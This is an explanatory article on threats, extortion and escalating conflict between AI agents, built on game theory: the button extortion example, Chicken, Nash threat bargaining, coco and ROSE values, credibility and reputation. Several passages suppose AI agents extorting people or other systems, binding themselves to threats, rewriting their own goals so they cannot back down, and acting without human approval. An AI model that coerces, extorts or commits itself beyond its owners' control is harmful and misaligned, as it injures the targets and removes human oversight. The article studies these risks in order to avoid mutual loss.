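# Threats and escalating conflict between AI agents: commitment, extortion and ways to avoid mutual loss

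## What a threat is, and why AI agents may threaten differently from people

A threat is an announcement that one will harm another agent unless it does something, or refrains from doing something. People, firms and states all make threats, and since the 1950s most of the tools for analysing threats have come from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. AI agents are programs that pursue a goal for somebody over many steps without asking permission for each one. They may also make and receive threats when they bargain or compete on behalf of owners whose interests clash.

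Baumann's *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each cares only about how much money they end up with. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. If Bob pays, Alice has $11,000 and he has $9,000. If he refuses and she presses the button, she has $9,500 and he has nothing. If he refuses and she doesn't press it, both still have $10,000. In game theory, a payoff is a number for how much a party values an outcome, which here is the amount of money that party ends up with.

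Alice is attempting extortion, which means demanding something by threatening to make the target worse off than the default. The default is what would have happened without any threat or offer, and here both would have kept their $10,000. Carrying out the threat would cost Alice money too, as is usual in extortion, so Bob has a reason to doubt that she would do it.

Trade, by contrast, leaves both parties better off than the default. A buyer who says she will walk away unless the price comes down is not making a threat in this sense, because if she leaves, the seller is no worse off than he would have been without her. Retaliation is harm in response to another agent's harmful or uncooperative act. Suppose Bob also has a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he presses it because she pressed hers, he retaliates. If he announces beforehand that he will do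 so, he is also making a threat, though he demands only that she leave him alone.

### Why so much depends on the default

Payoffs alone do not distinguish extortion from trade. Suppose Alice has $9,500, Bob has nothing, and a joint venture would earn them $10,500. Alice proposes to keep $1,500 of the earnings and give Bob $9,000. If he accepts, Alice ends with $11,000 and Bob with $9,000. If he declines, they stay at $9,500 and zero. These payoffs are the same as in the button case if Alice is certain to press the button when Bob refuses. In both cases, they are dividing $10,500 that they have only if they agree. This is why Baumann describes the payoff structure of extortion as equivalent to bargaining over gains from trade.

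The two cases have different starting points. The venture makes Bob $9,000 richer than he would have been, while the button makes him $1,000 poorer even if he complies. He would go out of his way to meet the first Alice and avoid the second. Baumann adds that giving in to extortion encourages others to try it, whereas a successful deal encourages others to offer deals.

The definition therefore depends on how we set the default, and nobody has a fully satisfactory rule for doing so. One candidate Baumann mentions is what an agent would do if it were simply pursuing its own interest. The rule works for Alice, who would never spend $500 to ruin Bob if she had nothing to gain by announcing it. It works less well for laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. A complete egoist would by default walk past a drowning stranger. A state that penalizes him for not helping threatens to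 make him worse off than that default, which is technically extortion. Yet most people would want such a law, because any of them might one day need rescuing. Baumann notes that one can also read the law as a kind of trade.

Philosophers who write about coercion also find that whether a proposal is a threat or an offer can depend on the default it is compared with. Throwing someone overboard plainly violates her rights, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* point out, it is less clear that refusing an easy rescue does. A rescuer who names a price is making an offer compared with what would happen in his absence, but a threat compared with the free rescue he may owe her. In a real dispute, each party can pick the default that suits it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States' default was a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviet Union's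 was that a state could station missiles on an ally's soil, as the Americans had done in Turkey, so each could sincerely regard the other as the one making threats.

Baumann himself thinks people condemn extortion and tolerate proportionate retaliation for practical reasons. Extortion makes most agents worse off, whereas the prospect of retaliation can keep them cooperating. This explains the rescue law well. Baumann also accepts the uncomfortable implication that an agent confident it will always be the threatener and never the target has no such reason to object to extortion.

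Threats reduce the parties' combined payoff mostly when they fail. When Bob pays, $1,000 changes hands and the total stays at $20,000. When Alice presses the button, the total falls to $9,500. An outcome is negative-sum if its total payoff is below that of the default. Baumann calls extortion in general negative-sum, which is reasonable on average, since threateners sometimes carry out their threats and both sides spend time and money preparing for them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses a different test. It counts as conflict any outcome, between agents whose interests partly overlap, that could be changed to make somebody better off and nobody worse off. By that test, pressing the button is conflict but Bob's payment, oddly, is not, because undoing the payment would cost Alice $1,000.

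### Two games

Two standard games recur in nearly all writing on this subject. Understanding them requires the idea of a Nash equilibrium, which is a choice of strategy by each player such that no player could do better by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium is appealing as a prediction because if everyone believed any other forecast, at least one player would want to do something different from what it predicted.

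*Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on conflict between AI systems, gives the following payoffs for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects, and player A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| A defects | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B cooperates, A gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets −2 by defecting and −3 by cooperating. Defecting is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect. Each then gets −2, although each would get −1 if both cooperated. The game is usually applied to arms races, in which two states would each be better off if both disarmed, but neither wants to disarm alone.

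Chicken takes its name from a contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton's payoffs for it are these:

| | B swerves | B drives on |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| A drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver should swerve if the other will drive on, since −1 is better than −10, and drive on if the other will swerve. This gives two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one in which the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, both choose at random. With these payoffs, each drives on one time in ten, so they crash on average once in a hundred meetings.

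Clifton uses the game of Chicken to model agents that can bind themselves to threats, and the button example shows why. Suppose Alice must decide whether to rig the button to fire automatically if no money arrives, and Bob must settle on a policy of paying or refusing before he knows what she has done. If Alice expects Bob to pay, she should rig the button, and if she has rigged it, he should pay. If she expects him to refuse, she should leave the button alone, and then he loses nothing by refusing. Both outcomes are equilibria. But if Alice rigs the button because she expects Bob to pay, and Bob refuses because he expects her to leave it alone, the button fires even though neither has made an error of logic.

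Game theory often cannot predict which equilibrium people will settle on. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that shared expectations largely determine this, and uses property as an example. Two people stand near an asset. Each can claim it or defer, and if both claim it they fight. Suppose the asset is worth 99 to the winner and a fight costs each of them 1. If everyone expects the first person to claim, the second does best to defer, and in the model ownership is just that expectation. Without it, in the equilibrium where both follow the same strategy, each claims 99 percent of the time. They then fight about 98 percent of the time, and each has an expected payoff of zero. A default in a bargaining dispute also depends on a shared expectation, which AI agents from different developers may lack when they deal with each other in a new setting.

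All of this assumes players who pursue their payoffs consistently. Clifton warns that AI systems, or the people operating them, may not do so. A system that learned its behaviour by trial and error may follow a messy set of rules of thumb that no table of payoffs can describe.

### From nuclear strategy to AI

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the game now known as the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950 at the Rand Corporation, an American research organisation. Rand was interested in game theory because of its possible uses in nuclear strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry. A few years later, the economist Thomas Schelling gave threats their classic treatment in *An Essay on Bargaining*. He observed that some threats merely inform the other side of what one would do anyway, such as fighting back when attacked. More puzzling is a threat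 to do something the threatener would rather not do, which works only if the threatener finds a way to commit to carrying it out. The essay became a chapter of Schelling's 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, which Myerson credits with pushing game theorists to take commitment, timing and information seriously.

Interest in threats between AI systems developed in a much smaller circle. The Foundational Research Institute, founded in 2013, worked on what its members call s-risks, or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. One way such suffering might come about is if a very powerful system carried out a threat. By 2017 Baumann was writing about how to deflect threats against AI systems. In *Research priorities for preventing threats*, he thanks the institute's researchers for drawing his attention to the problem. His list of open questions includes whether advanced AI could bind itself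 to carry out threats, and how anyone could prevent that. Clifton's agenda followed in January 2020. That March, the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk (2020), with Clifton as its new research director.

Others outside that circle have since taken up the subject. Hammond and colleagues, a group of several dozen researchers from universities and AI companies, list coercion and extortion among the ways advanced AI agents may come into conflict. They say the harm could be to people, such as the release of private information, or to other AI systems, such as a hack that cuts off their resources.

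### What could change when the agents are software

Even a carefully designed AI agent that faithfully serves its owner, with no grudges or pride of its own, can come into conflict with other agents, because its owner's interests can clash with someone else's. A tiny clash may be enough to leave both sides much worse off. Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, describe two agents that jointly provide a service, each choosing a level of quality from 0 to 7. The service is only as good as the lower of the two levels. Both agents care mostly about the quality of the whole, but each gets a small bonus for choosing a lower level than the other. If both choose 7, each has a payoff of 9. An agent that drops to 6 while the other stays at 7 gets 10, so each has a reason to undercut the other, and the same is true at every level down to zero. The only equilibrium is for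 both to choose 0, with a payoff of 2 each.

Several features of software could change how threats work. One is that a program's code can be open to inspection, so the other party can read what it will do instead of guessing. It is unclear which side this favours. Alice has no reason to threaten Bob if she can see that his program never pays, but if Bob can see that Alice's program always carries out its threats, he has a strong reason to pay.

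Software is also easy to copy, so the same product may act for many owners, and an agent may face a near-duplicate of itself. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy, an agent might reason that the copy will make the same choice it does, and so cooperate. Conitzer and Oesterheld explain that philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about whether this reasoning is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one would expect to be true given that one performs it, but not under causal decision theory, which counts only what the act brings about, because one agent's choice does not cause the other's. Hammond and colleagues extend the argument to aggression, where an agent that expects similar agents to do as it does has a reason not to strike. But if one copy gives in to a certain kind of demand, a threatener can guess that the others will too.

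People have only clumsy ways to bind themselves. Schelling lists reputation, contracts with third parties, and handing the matter over to an agent who is paid only for carrying out the threat and bears none of the further losses. Software could easily fill that last role. An AI agent might also rewrite its own goals, or build a successor that cannot back down. The law currently denies people some such devices. Clifton notes that a threatener typically cannot ask the authorities to lock him up if he fails to carry out his threat. The ability to bind themselves could also help AI agents keep peaceful bargains. However, Clifton suggests that AI agents might find it harder to be believed, because they lack the signs of anger that humans evolved.

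AI agents may also escalate a conflict faster than people would. In the "flash crash" of 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell by about 9 percent in a very short time, and high-frequency trading programs played a major part. Those programs weren't threatening anybody, but the episode shows how far interacting software can go before a person steps in. Hammond and colleagues think AI could help to settle disputes by searching through more possible agreements than humans can, or by monitoring the agreements they reach. They also warn that delegating to AI agents could increase the speed and scale of conflict. Having a person approve each demand and refusal would slow the agents down, but Hammond and colleagues expect autonomous agents to have a competitive advantage over those that wait for a human, which gives owners a reason to skip this check.

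## What a threat is worth to the agent that makes it

Alice's threat earns her $1,000 if Bob pays and costs her $500 if he refuses and she presses the button. Game theorists have two standard ways to value such a threat. In the take-it-or-leave-it model, Alice names a demand and Bob accepts or refuses it. In the bargaining model, they negotiate the amount, each knowing what the other will do if the talks fail. The button earns Alice $4,750 in the bargaining model, but at most $1,000 in the take-it-or-leave-it model if that is what she demands.

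### Take it or leave it

Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses to pay. If Bob pays with probability p, her expected gain is 1,000p − 500(1 − p), which is positive when p is greater than 500/1,500, or one third. In general, a threatener who is bound to follow through profits on average if the target gives in with probability greater than cost/(gain + cost).

Bob has to compare a certain loss of $1,000 with a risk of losing $10,000. If q is the probability that Alice will press, refusing costs him $10,000q on average, so he should pay if q is above 1/10. In general, his threshold is the demand divided by the harm. Bob is in a weak position here, since he should pay even if he is 85 percent sure that she is bluffing.

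In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture, Ellsberg (1968) set out this kind of choice as a table in which the victim complies or resists, and the threatener accepts the refusal or punishes it. Bob's threshold is usually called his critical risk, the highest chance of punishment at which he should still refuse. Ellsberg concluded that successful blackmail is an art outside the scope of logic, because the payoffs and risks are each side's subjective estimates. Bob can use the formula to decide what to do given his estimate of q, but Alice will try to change that estimate.

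Paying can also cost Bob more than the sum demanded. If he expects that paying Alice will lead to two more demands of $1,000, and that he will pay those too, giving in costs him $3,000 and his critical risk rises to 3/10.

### Three ratios

Baumann puts the same quantities into three ratios in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. His printed formula for r1 has a stray minus sign, which the table leaves out.

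| Ratio | What it compares | Button example |
|---|---|---|
| r1 | Alice's gain if Bob pays, to her loss if she presses | 1,000/500 = 2 |
| r2 | Bob's loss if he pays, to his further loss if he refuses and she presses | 1,000/9,000 = 1/9 |
| t | the harm to Bob, to the cost to Alice | 10,000/500 = 20 |

Baumann expects extortion to work well only if r1 is above 1, r2 is below 1 and t is above 1. He offers these conditions as heuristics, without proof.

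Alice's threshold equals 1/(1 + r1), so if r1 is above 1, she can profit even when Bob is somewhat more likely to refuse than to pay. Bob's critical risk equals r2/(1 + r2), so if r2 is below 1, he may have to pay even when he thinks she is probably bluffing. A threat can also be profitable when r1 is below 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, r1 would be only 0.2 and her threshold would be 5/6. Baumann considers the threat much less plausible in that case, but it would still be profitable if she were 90 percent sure that Bob would pay.

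The condition on t is harder to justify, as neither threshold depends on it. Baumann imagines a button that destroys all of Alice's money as well as Bob's, so that t is 1, and says that her threat would lack credibility. But raising her cost to $10,000 also cuts r1 to 0.1 and lifts her threshold to 10/11, which is enough to explain the lack of credibility. Comparing Bob's harm with Alice's cost also requires a common scale. Money provides one here, but other kinds of payoff may not have one, and multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by ten would then make t ten times larger without changing his choices.

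### What a counterthreat changes

Bob's button destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. Baumann observes in *Factors of extortion scenarios* that if Bob is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, the effect is the same as if her button cost her $2,500 and him $11,000. This assumes Bob can go into debt.

| | Alice's button only | Bob will retaliate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Alice of pressing | $500 | $2,500 |
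| Harm to Bob | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| r1 | 2 | 0.4 |
| r2 | 1/9 | 1/10 |
| t | 20 | 4.4 |
| Alice's threshold | 1/3 | 5/7 |
| Bob's critical risk | 1/10 | 1/11 |

Alice now has to be more than 71 percent sure that Bob will pay. Bob is slightly worse off than before, because he will spend another $1,000 on retaliating if he refuses and she presses. The counterthreat therefore helps him only by discouraging her from making the threat at all, which it can do even if she isn't certain he would retaliate. If she thinks there is one chance in four that he would, pressing costs her $1,000 on average, and she has to be more than 50 percent sure that he will pay.

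Bob could also press his button whenever someone threatens him, whatever happens next. Alice would then lose $2,000 even if he paid her $1,000, so the threat could never be profitable. But this policy costs Bob $1,000 each time someone threatens him, and it may start a longer fight.

Baumann uses the Cold War as a real example. Neither superpower had much reason to demand money from the other under threat of a nuclear strike, since the other could strike back. He thinks that r2 and t both favoured such a threat and that only r1 weighed against it. But he also counts retaliation among the threatener's losses, and by that method t would have been low too.

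Criminal penalties also lower r1 by making extortion worse for the threatener. A potential target can lower it too, by holding its wealth in a form that is useless to anyone else. If Bob had a doctorate instead of money, and Alice had a button that would annul it and erase what he had learned, she could hurt him badly but would have nothing to demand.

### The size of the threat and of the demand

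Now suppose that Alice can choose how much harm the button does, and that it destroys $20 of Bob's money for every $1 of hers. She still wants $1,000, and she has to threaten more harm if Bob thinks she is less likely to press. If he is certain that she would, she only has to threaten slightly more than $1,000 of harm, which would cost her about $50 to carry out. If he thinks there is only a one in ten chance, she has to threaten the full $10,000.

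Baumann leaves open how large a threat an extortionist would choose. He notes that a larger threat lowers r2, which helps Alice, but also lowers r1, which hurts her. The lower r1 affects Alice only when Bob refuses. A larger threat therefore adds little to her expected loss if targets nearly always give in, but adds a lot if many refuse however great the harm.

The size of the demand matters as well. Suppose Alice doesn't know how seriously Bob takes her, and treats every value of q between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Bob will refuse a demand for D dollars if q is below D/10,000, so she expects him to refuse with probability D/10,000. Demanding $1,000 brings her 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 500 = $850 on average. If she reasons correctly, she will demand $4,750, which brings her the highest average, about $2,256. But Bob refuses that demand 47.5 percent of the time, and the button then destroys $10,500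 in all.

This helps explain why *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, a chapter on threats between states, concludes that coercion is more likely to succeed against a target that the threatener believes to be highly resolved. A threatener who expects strong resistance has reason to ask for less, and a target is more likely to grant a small demand. If demands were all the same size, one would expect coercion to succeed less often against such a target.

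### Threatening with a reward

An agent can make a threat even if it cannot harm the target itself. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) analyses a scheme in which the extortioner demands a fee and threatens that, if the target does not pay, it will reward another player for doing something that hurts the target.

Suppose a café does well on Sundays because the café next door stays closed. If the neighbour opened, he would lose $20 and the first café would lose $100 in trade. An outsider threatens to give the neighbour $25 for every Sunday he opens unless the first café pays a fee. The $25 would more than cover the neighbour's loss, so he would open, and the first café should pay any fee below $100 to prevent this. If it does, the outsider collects the fee without spending anything.

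The reward has to be just large enough to change what the neighbour prefers to do, and the fee cannot be more than the change would cost the target. The scheme also has to be binding, because once the café has refused, the outsider has no reason to hand over $25. Ramírez and colleagues suggest that artificial agents could solve this with smart contracts, blockchain programs that make payments automatically when set conditions are met.

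### Several threateners, or several targets

If ten people each demanded $1,000 from Bob, paying them all would take everything he has. He would lose nothing by refusing, and some of them might then carry out their threats. Baumann uses the term "threat auction" for a contest in which extortionists outbid one another with larger threats against the same target. He tentatively expects such auctions to work badly for the extortionists, because the target gains more from a policy of never giving in when there are more extortionists.

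Baumann also considers the opposite case, where Alice's button would destroy $1,000 belonging to each of ten people. If the ten always retaliate together, threatening any one of them brings her as much retaliation as before for a tenth of the money. If they don't, she can threaten them one at a time without being punished. He suggests that ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay, may work this way.

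Threatening all ten at once is harder. If Alice will hold back only when everyone pays, anyone who expects somebody else to refuse has no reason to pay. Baumann speculates that an advanced AI system might split itself into many agents to make itself harder to extort. He isn't confident that this would work, and he thinks joining with others might be better.

### Bargaining with binding threats

A target that can only say yes or no is in an unusually bad position, since most negotiators can make a counter-offer. The mathematician John Nash had already studied how two parties might divide the gains from an agreement when the disagreement point, the payoffs each gets if bargaining fails, is fixed. His *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended this to bargaining with threats. Each party first commits itself to what it will do if there is no agreement. These commitments determine the disagreement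 point, and the parties then divide the gains from agreeing.

Without any threats, the disagreement point is the default of $10,000 each, and there is nothing to bargain over. If Alice commits to pressing the button, the disagreement point becomes $9,500 for her and nothing for Bob. An agreement that she won't press it saves them $10,500 in total. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of their gains over the disagreement point. If money can pass freely between them, each gains $5,250, so Alice ends up with $14,750 and Bob with $5,250.

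If Bob also commits to pressing his button, the disagreement point is $7,500 for Alice and a debt of $1,000 for Bob. Together they would have $6,500, which is $13,500 less than if nobody presses a button. Each gets half of that difference, $6,750, on top of their disagreement payoff, so Alice ends up with $14,250 and Bob with $5,750. The counterthreat raised Alice's threshold from 1/3 to 5/7 in the take-it-or-leave-it model, but here it recovers only $500 for Bob.

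In this model, a threat is worth half the difference between the harm it would do and what it would cost. Alice's button is worth (10,000 − 500)/2 = $4,750, and Bob's is worth (2,000 − 1,000)/2 = $500. Baumann's condition on t therefore makes sense here, because a threat has value only if t is above 1. A button that destroyed equal amounts of both parties' money would be worthless. Worryingly, a larger threat is always better for Alice as long as each extra dollar of cost does more than a dollar of harm, and the chance of refusal no longer gives her a reason to limit it.

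### The coco value

*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives a general formula for such divisions, called the cooperative-competitive value, or coco value. Each player gets half of the largest total the two could earn together. The stronger player then gains a second amount, which the weaker one loses. This amount is what the stronger player would get in a hypothetical contest where each player tries to maximize half the difference between its own payoff and the other's.

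In one example, two hot-dog sellers must each choose between the airport, where customers will buy 40 hot dogs, and the beach, where they will buy 100. If both choose the same place, they split the sales. The first seller makes $1 on each hot dog and the second makes $2. The first seller's profit comes first in each cell.

| | Second at airport | Second at beach |
|---|---|---|
| First at airport | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
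| First at beach | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

The sellers earn the most together, $240, when the first goes to the airport and the second to the beach. An equal split would give each $120. In the imagined contest both go to the beach, where the second seller earns $50 more than the first. The coco value shifts half of that difference, $25, from the first seller to the second, which gives them $95 and $145. To reach those amounts, the first seller goes to the airport and earns $40, and the second pays him $55.

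Kalai and Kalai note that earlier solutions by Nash, Howard Raiffa, Reinhard Selten and others all agree with the coco value for two players who have full information and can pay each other. They agree because, when such payments are possible, these rules all divide the gains over the disagreement point equally.

The hot-dog division seems fair because both sellers really would go to the beach without a deal. That is the game's only equilibrium, so the disagreement point is also the default. In the button case the disagreement point is not the default, but the coco formula treats both cases the same way. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) points out that bargaining from Nash's threat point can leave a player worse off than in an ordinary Nash equilibrium, as happens to Bob, who gets $5,250 instead of $10,000. One of the axioms from which Kalai and Kalai derive their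 formula is that losing an option can never make a player better off. This guarantees that Alice never loses by acquiring a destructive button, though the axiom seems harmless in the hot-dog case.

*Cooperative strategic games* (2021) extends the value to more than two players. The calculation pits every possible coalition against everyone outside it and averages the results. Suppose Carol also has $10,000 and a button like Alice's. Alice and Carol then get about $13,167 each, and Bob gets about $3,667. Adding Carol makes Bob poorer and also reduces Alice's gain from $4,750 to $3,167, because Alice can no longer protect Bob's money by leaving her own button alone.

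In games with many steps, the result can depend on the method of calculation. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) describes a step-by-step version of the coco value that can give players unequal shares even when no coalition has any threat over the game as a whole. A player who can steer the game toward valuable situations gets credit at each step, as if that ability were a threat.

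### Why nobody presses the button

No threat is carried out in Nash's model. If Alice pressed, she and Bob would lose a total of $10,500, so there is some agreement that both prefer. The model assumes that they find one and can enforce it. The threats still affect the division because they determine how much each would lose without a deal.

For this to work, both parties must know the payoffs, believe each other's commitments and accept the same rule for dividing the gains. Otherwise, the outcome can be worse, as in the take-it-or-leave-it model, where Alice does not know how seriously Bob takes her. Her best demand there is $4,750, the same amount she gets from him in Nash's model, but she has to press the button 47.5 percent of the time.

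Nash also assumes that the parties would carry out their threats if talks failed, even at a loss to themselves. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply similar reasoning to parties who deal with each other repeatedly and can sign contracts. They say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in that setting.

### A rule that tries to ignore threats

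A designer of AI agents may not want a bargaining rule that rewards whichever agent builds the most destructive threat. The coco value does this because it is based on a contest in which hurting the opponent counts as much as helping oneself. Each side in that contest maximizes its own payoff minus its opponent's, as the forum post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)* describes. In September 2022 Diffractor, a pseudonymous forum writer, proposed an alternative called the ROSE (random-order surplus extraction) value.

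A player's ROSE value is the average of what it gets from moving first and from moving second when a coin toss decides the order. The first mover commits to an action and expects the other to respond in its own interest. It then pays the other just enough to choose the response that gives the largest total payoff instead, and keeps what is left. The second mover gets the largest total payoff the two could have reached, minus the first mover's share.

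Suppose Alice moves first. If she leaves the button alone, the total is $20,000 and Bob would have $10,000 in any case, so she can claim $10,000. If she presses it, she can claim only $9,500, so she leaves it alone. If Bob moves first, he expects Alice not to press the button, because that is best for her, so he can also claim $10,000. Each of them has a ROSE value of $10,000, so the button is worth nothing to Alice.

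This protection works against harm that falls on Bob whatever he does, but Alice may be able to rig the button to fire only if he doesn't pay her $1,000. If she moves first, Bob's best response is to pay, which leaves him with $9,000 and her with $11,000. If Bob moves first, he commits himself not to pay, and each of them gets $10,000. On average, Alice gets $10,500 and Bob gets $9,500. She gains half of whatever she demands, so if she demanded nearly all of Bob's money, she would average nearly $15,000, slightly more than Nash's model gives her.

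A threat-resistant rule can also fail if only one side uses it. Suppose Alice's agent insists on the $4,750 that the coco value gives her, while Bob's agent follows the ROSE value and offers her at most $500. The agents cannot agree, and if Alice's agent has committed to pressing the button, Alice is left with $9,500 and Bob with nothing.

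## What makes a threat credible

A threat is credible if the target has good reason to believe that the threatener will carry it out. Bob seems to have no such reason, because once he has refused to pay, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her nothing. Game theorists reach this result by backward induction, which means working out the last decision first. Alice moves last, and she will keep her $500. Bob can foresee this, so he refuses. Alice can foresee his refusal, so she has no reason to make the threat.

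The threat can still be part of a Nash equilibrium in which Alice plans to press if Bob refuses, and Bob plans to pay. She loses nothing by planning this as long as he pays, but she would not press if he actually refused.

Theorists exclude such plans by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point onward. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. After Bob refuses, all that remains is Alice's choice between losing $500 and losing nothing, so no subgame perfect equilibrium includes a plan to press. The Effective Altruism Foundation's online edition of Clifton's agenda concludes from a similar game that rational agents who meet only once never carry out threats.

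Real threats do sometimes work, and each explanation of why they work changes something about the game.

### Giving up the choice

Alice could remove her option of not pressing, or make that option worse for herself. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) compares this to the "last clear chance", a legal doctrine about who could still have prevented an accident. A driver who speeds up until he can no longer stop leaves that chance to the other driver, who then has to give way.

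Suppose Alice signs a contract to pay Carol $600 if Bob refuses and Alice doesn't press the button. Pressing would cost Alice $500 and holding back $600, so she would press. But Carol gets nothing if Alice presses, so after a refusal Alice could offer her $250 to tear up the contract, and both would be better off than if Alice pressed. Bob can foresee this. Schelling argues that such a contract only moves the negotiation to a third party, so it binds Alice only if Carol is hard to reach or has her own reasons never to renegotiate. An insurance company, for instance, can threaten to sue more convincingly than a private motorist, because it has a reputation to protect in later accidents.

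Vague terms weaken a threat because both Alice and Bob want a loophole once it has failed. If she has sworn to press unless he pays "a reasonable sum", he can send her five dollars and invite her to call it reasonable.

Bob also has to learn of the commitment before he decides. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he never finds at home. Being out of reach helps Bob only if Alice knows he is out of reach before she commits. If she has already committed and he ignores her message, the button fires. Bob might also commit first, but if both commit at once, they may be stuck with incompatible positions.

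Machines seem well suited to this kind of commitment, because a machine has no incentive to back down unless somebody gives it one. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) used survey experiments to test whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They presented British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia. All three studies gave some evidence that automated threats were more credible or more effective than threats that left the launch to a person, though they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". The respondents were judging a system described to them, whereas a real government would also have to persuade its enemy that the system existed and that nobody could switch it off.

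The Soviet Union built something close to such a system, known as Dead Hand. Once activated, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it then found no working link to the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a bunker, so a person still had the final choice. Soviet officials apparently told outsiders little about it, which limited its value as a threat. Removing the officer in the bunker would have been dangerous, because a commitment that nobody can cancel remains in force even when it rests on a mistake. In September 1983, for example, a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American strike, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to pass the report on.

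### Reputation

Alice may also have a reason to press if other targets are watching. Suppose she meets a new target every month, and each knows what she did before. Her discount factor is 0.9, so she values a dollar next month at 90 cents today and a dollar the month after at 81 cents. A dollar every month, starting next month, is then worth $0.90 + $0.81 + $0.729 + … = $9 today.

If pressing raises each later target's chance of paying $1,000 by x, the gain is worth 9 × $1,000x, or $9,000x. This exceeds the $500 cost of pressing if x is above 500/9,000, or about 5.6 percentage points. With a discount factor of 0.5, an extra dollar from each later target is worth only $1 in total, so x would have to be above 50 percentage points.

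The figure of 5.6 points applies if Alice has to press only once. If nobody pays a threatener who has ever backed down, she has to press whenever anybody refuses. Each later target then brings her 1,000p − 500(1 − p) on average, where p is the share who pay. Nine times that amount has to exceed the $500 cost of her first demonstration, so p must be above about 37 percent. This is a little higher than the one-third threshold for a threatener who is already bound and doesn't have that cost to recover.

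Both calculations assume there is always another target. If everyone knows which target is the last, the argument for reputation seems to fail. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, Selten (1974) imagined a chain store with branches in 20 towns. In each town in turn, a local competitor decides whether to open a rival shop. If it does, the store can share the market or fight a price war that hurts both. One would expect the store to fight the first few competitors to scare off the rest.

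Backward induction leads to the opposite conclusion. In the twentieth town there are no competitors left to deter, so the store shares the market whatever it has done before. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* explains that fighting in the nineteenth town is then pointless too, because the last competitor will enter anyway. The same argument applies to every earlier town, back to the first. Selten called the gap between this reasoning and plausible behaviour "disturbing", and thought that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

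Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, found another solution by adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs. In the button example, suppose Alice will threaten 20 people in turn, with no discounting. Each target thinks there is a 2 percent chance that she is vindictive and always presses the button after a refusal. Otherwise she is ordinary and dislikes losing $500.

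The twentieth target pays only if the chance of her pressing is at least 10 percent, the same as Bob's critical risk. His suspicion that Alice is vindictive is only 2 percent, so he refuses, and an ordinary Alice does not press. But if the nineteenth target refuses, an ordinary Alice might get the twentieth to pay by imitating a vindictive one. In equilibrium, she presses at a rate such that seeing her press raises the last target's suspicion from 2 percent to 10 percent. The total chance of a press, counting both kinds of Alice, must then be 20 percent, because the 2 percent chance that she is vindictive has to be a tenth of it. The nineteenth target therefore faces a 20 percent risk, which is above his own threshold, and he pays.

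The 18 targets before him pay as well, because an ordinary Alice has even more to gain by acting tough with them. She collects $19,000 without pressing once. With two targets left, a suspicion of 1 in 100 is enough to make the next one pay. With three left, 1 in 1,000 is enough, and each additional target divides the required suspicion by ten. Milgrom and Roberts reached a similar result for price wars in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, also published in 1982.

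The targets have to believe that Alice might be vindictive. If they can inspect her and see that she is ordinary, the effect disappears, which is one reason readable software might make bluffing harder. The paradox also returns in a variant of the chain-store game where the store has a small chance of being able to bind itself and its rivals sometimes misread whether it has done so.

Reputation can also fail when the stakes rise. *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, a 2020 forum post, points out that an agent planning for the very long term has reason to keep its word while little is at stake, whatever it intends to do later. In a struggle that might eliminate the other players, it may expect few future dealings in which its reputation would matter. One commenter replied that if honesty in small matters is such weak evidence, fewer agents will bother to fake it, and it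 will become better evidence again. Reputation is also less reliable for software because an update can change how an agent behaves while its name and record stay the same.

### Leaving something to chance

A threatener who would never choose disaster may still be willing to risk it. Schelling's example is a man in a rowing boat who says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both." Nobody would believe him. If he starts rocking the boat, the other passenger has a reason to row, because the boat might tip over even if neither wants it to.

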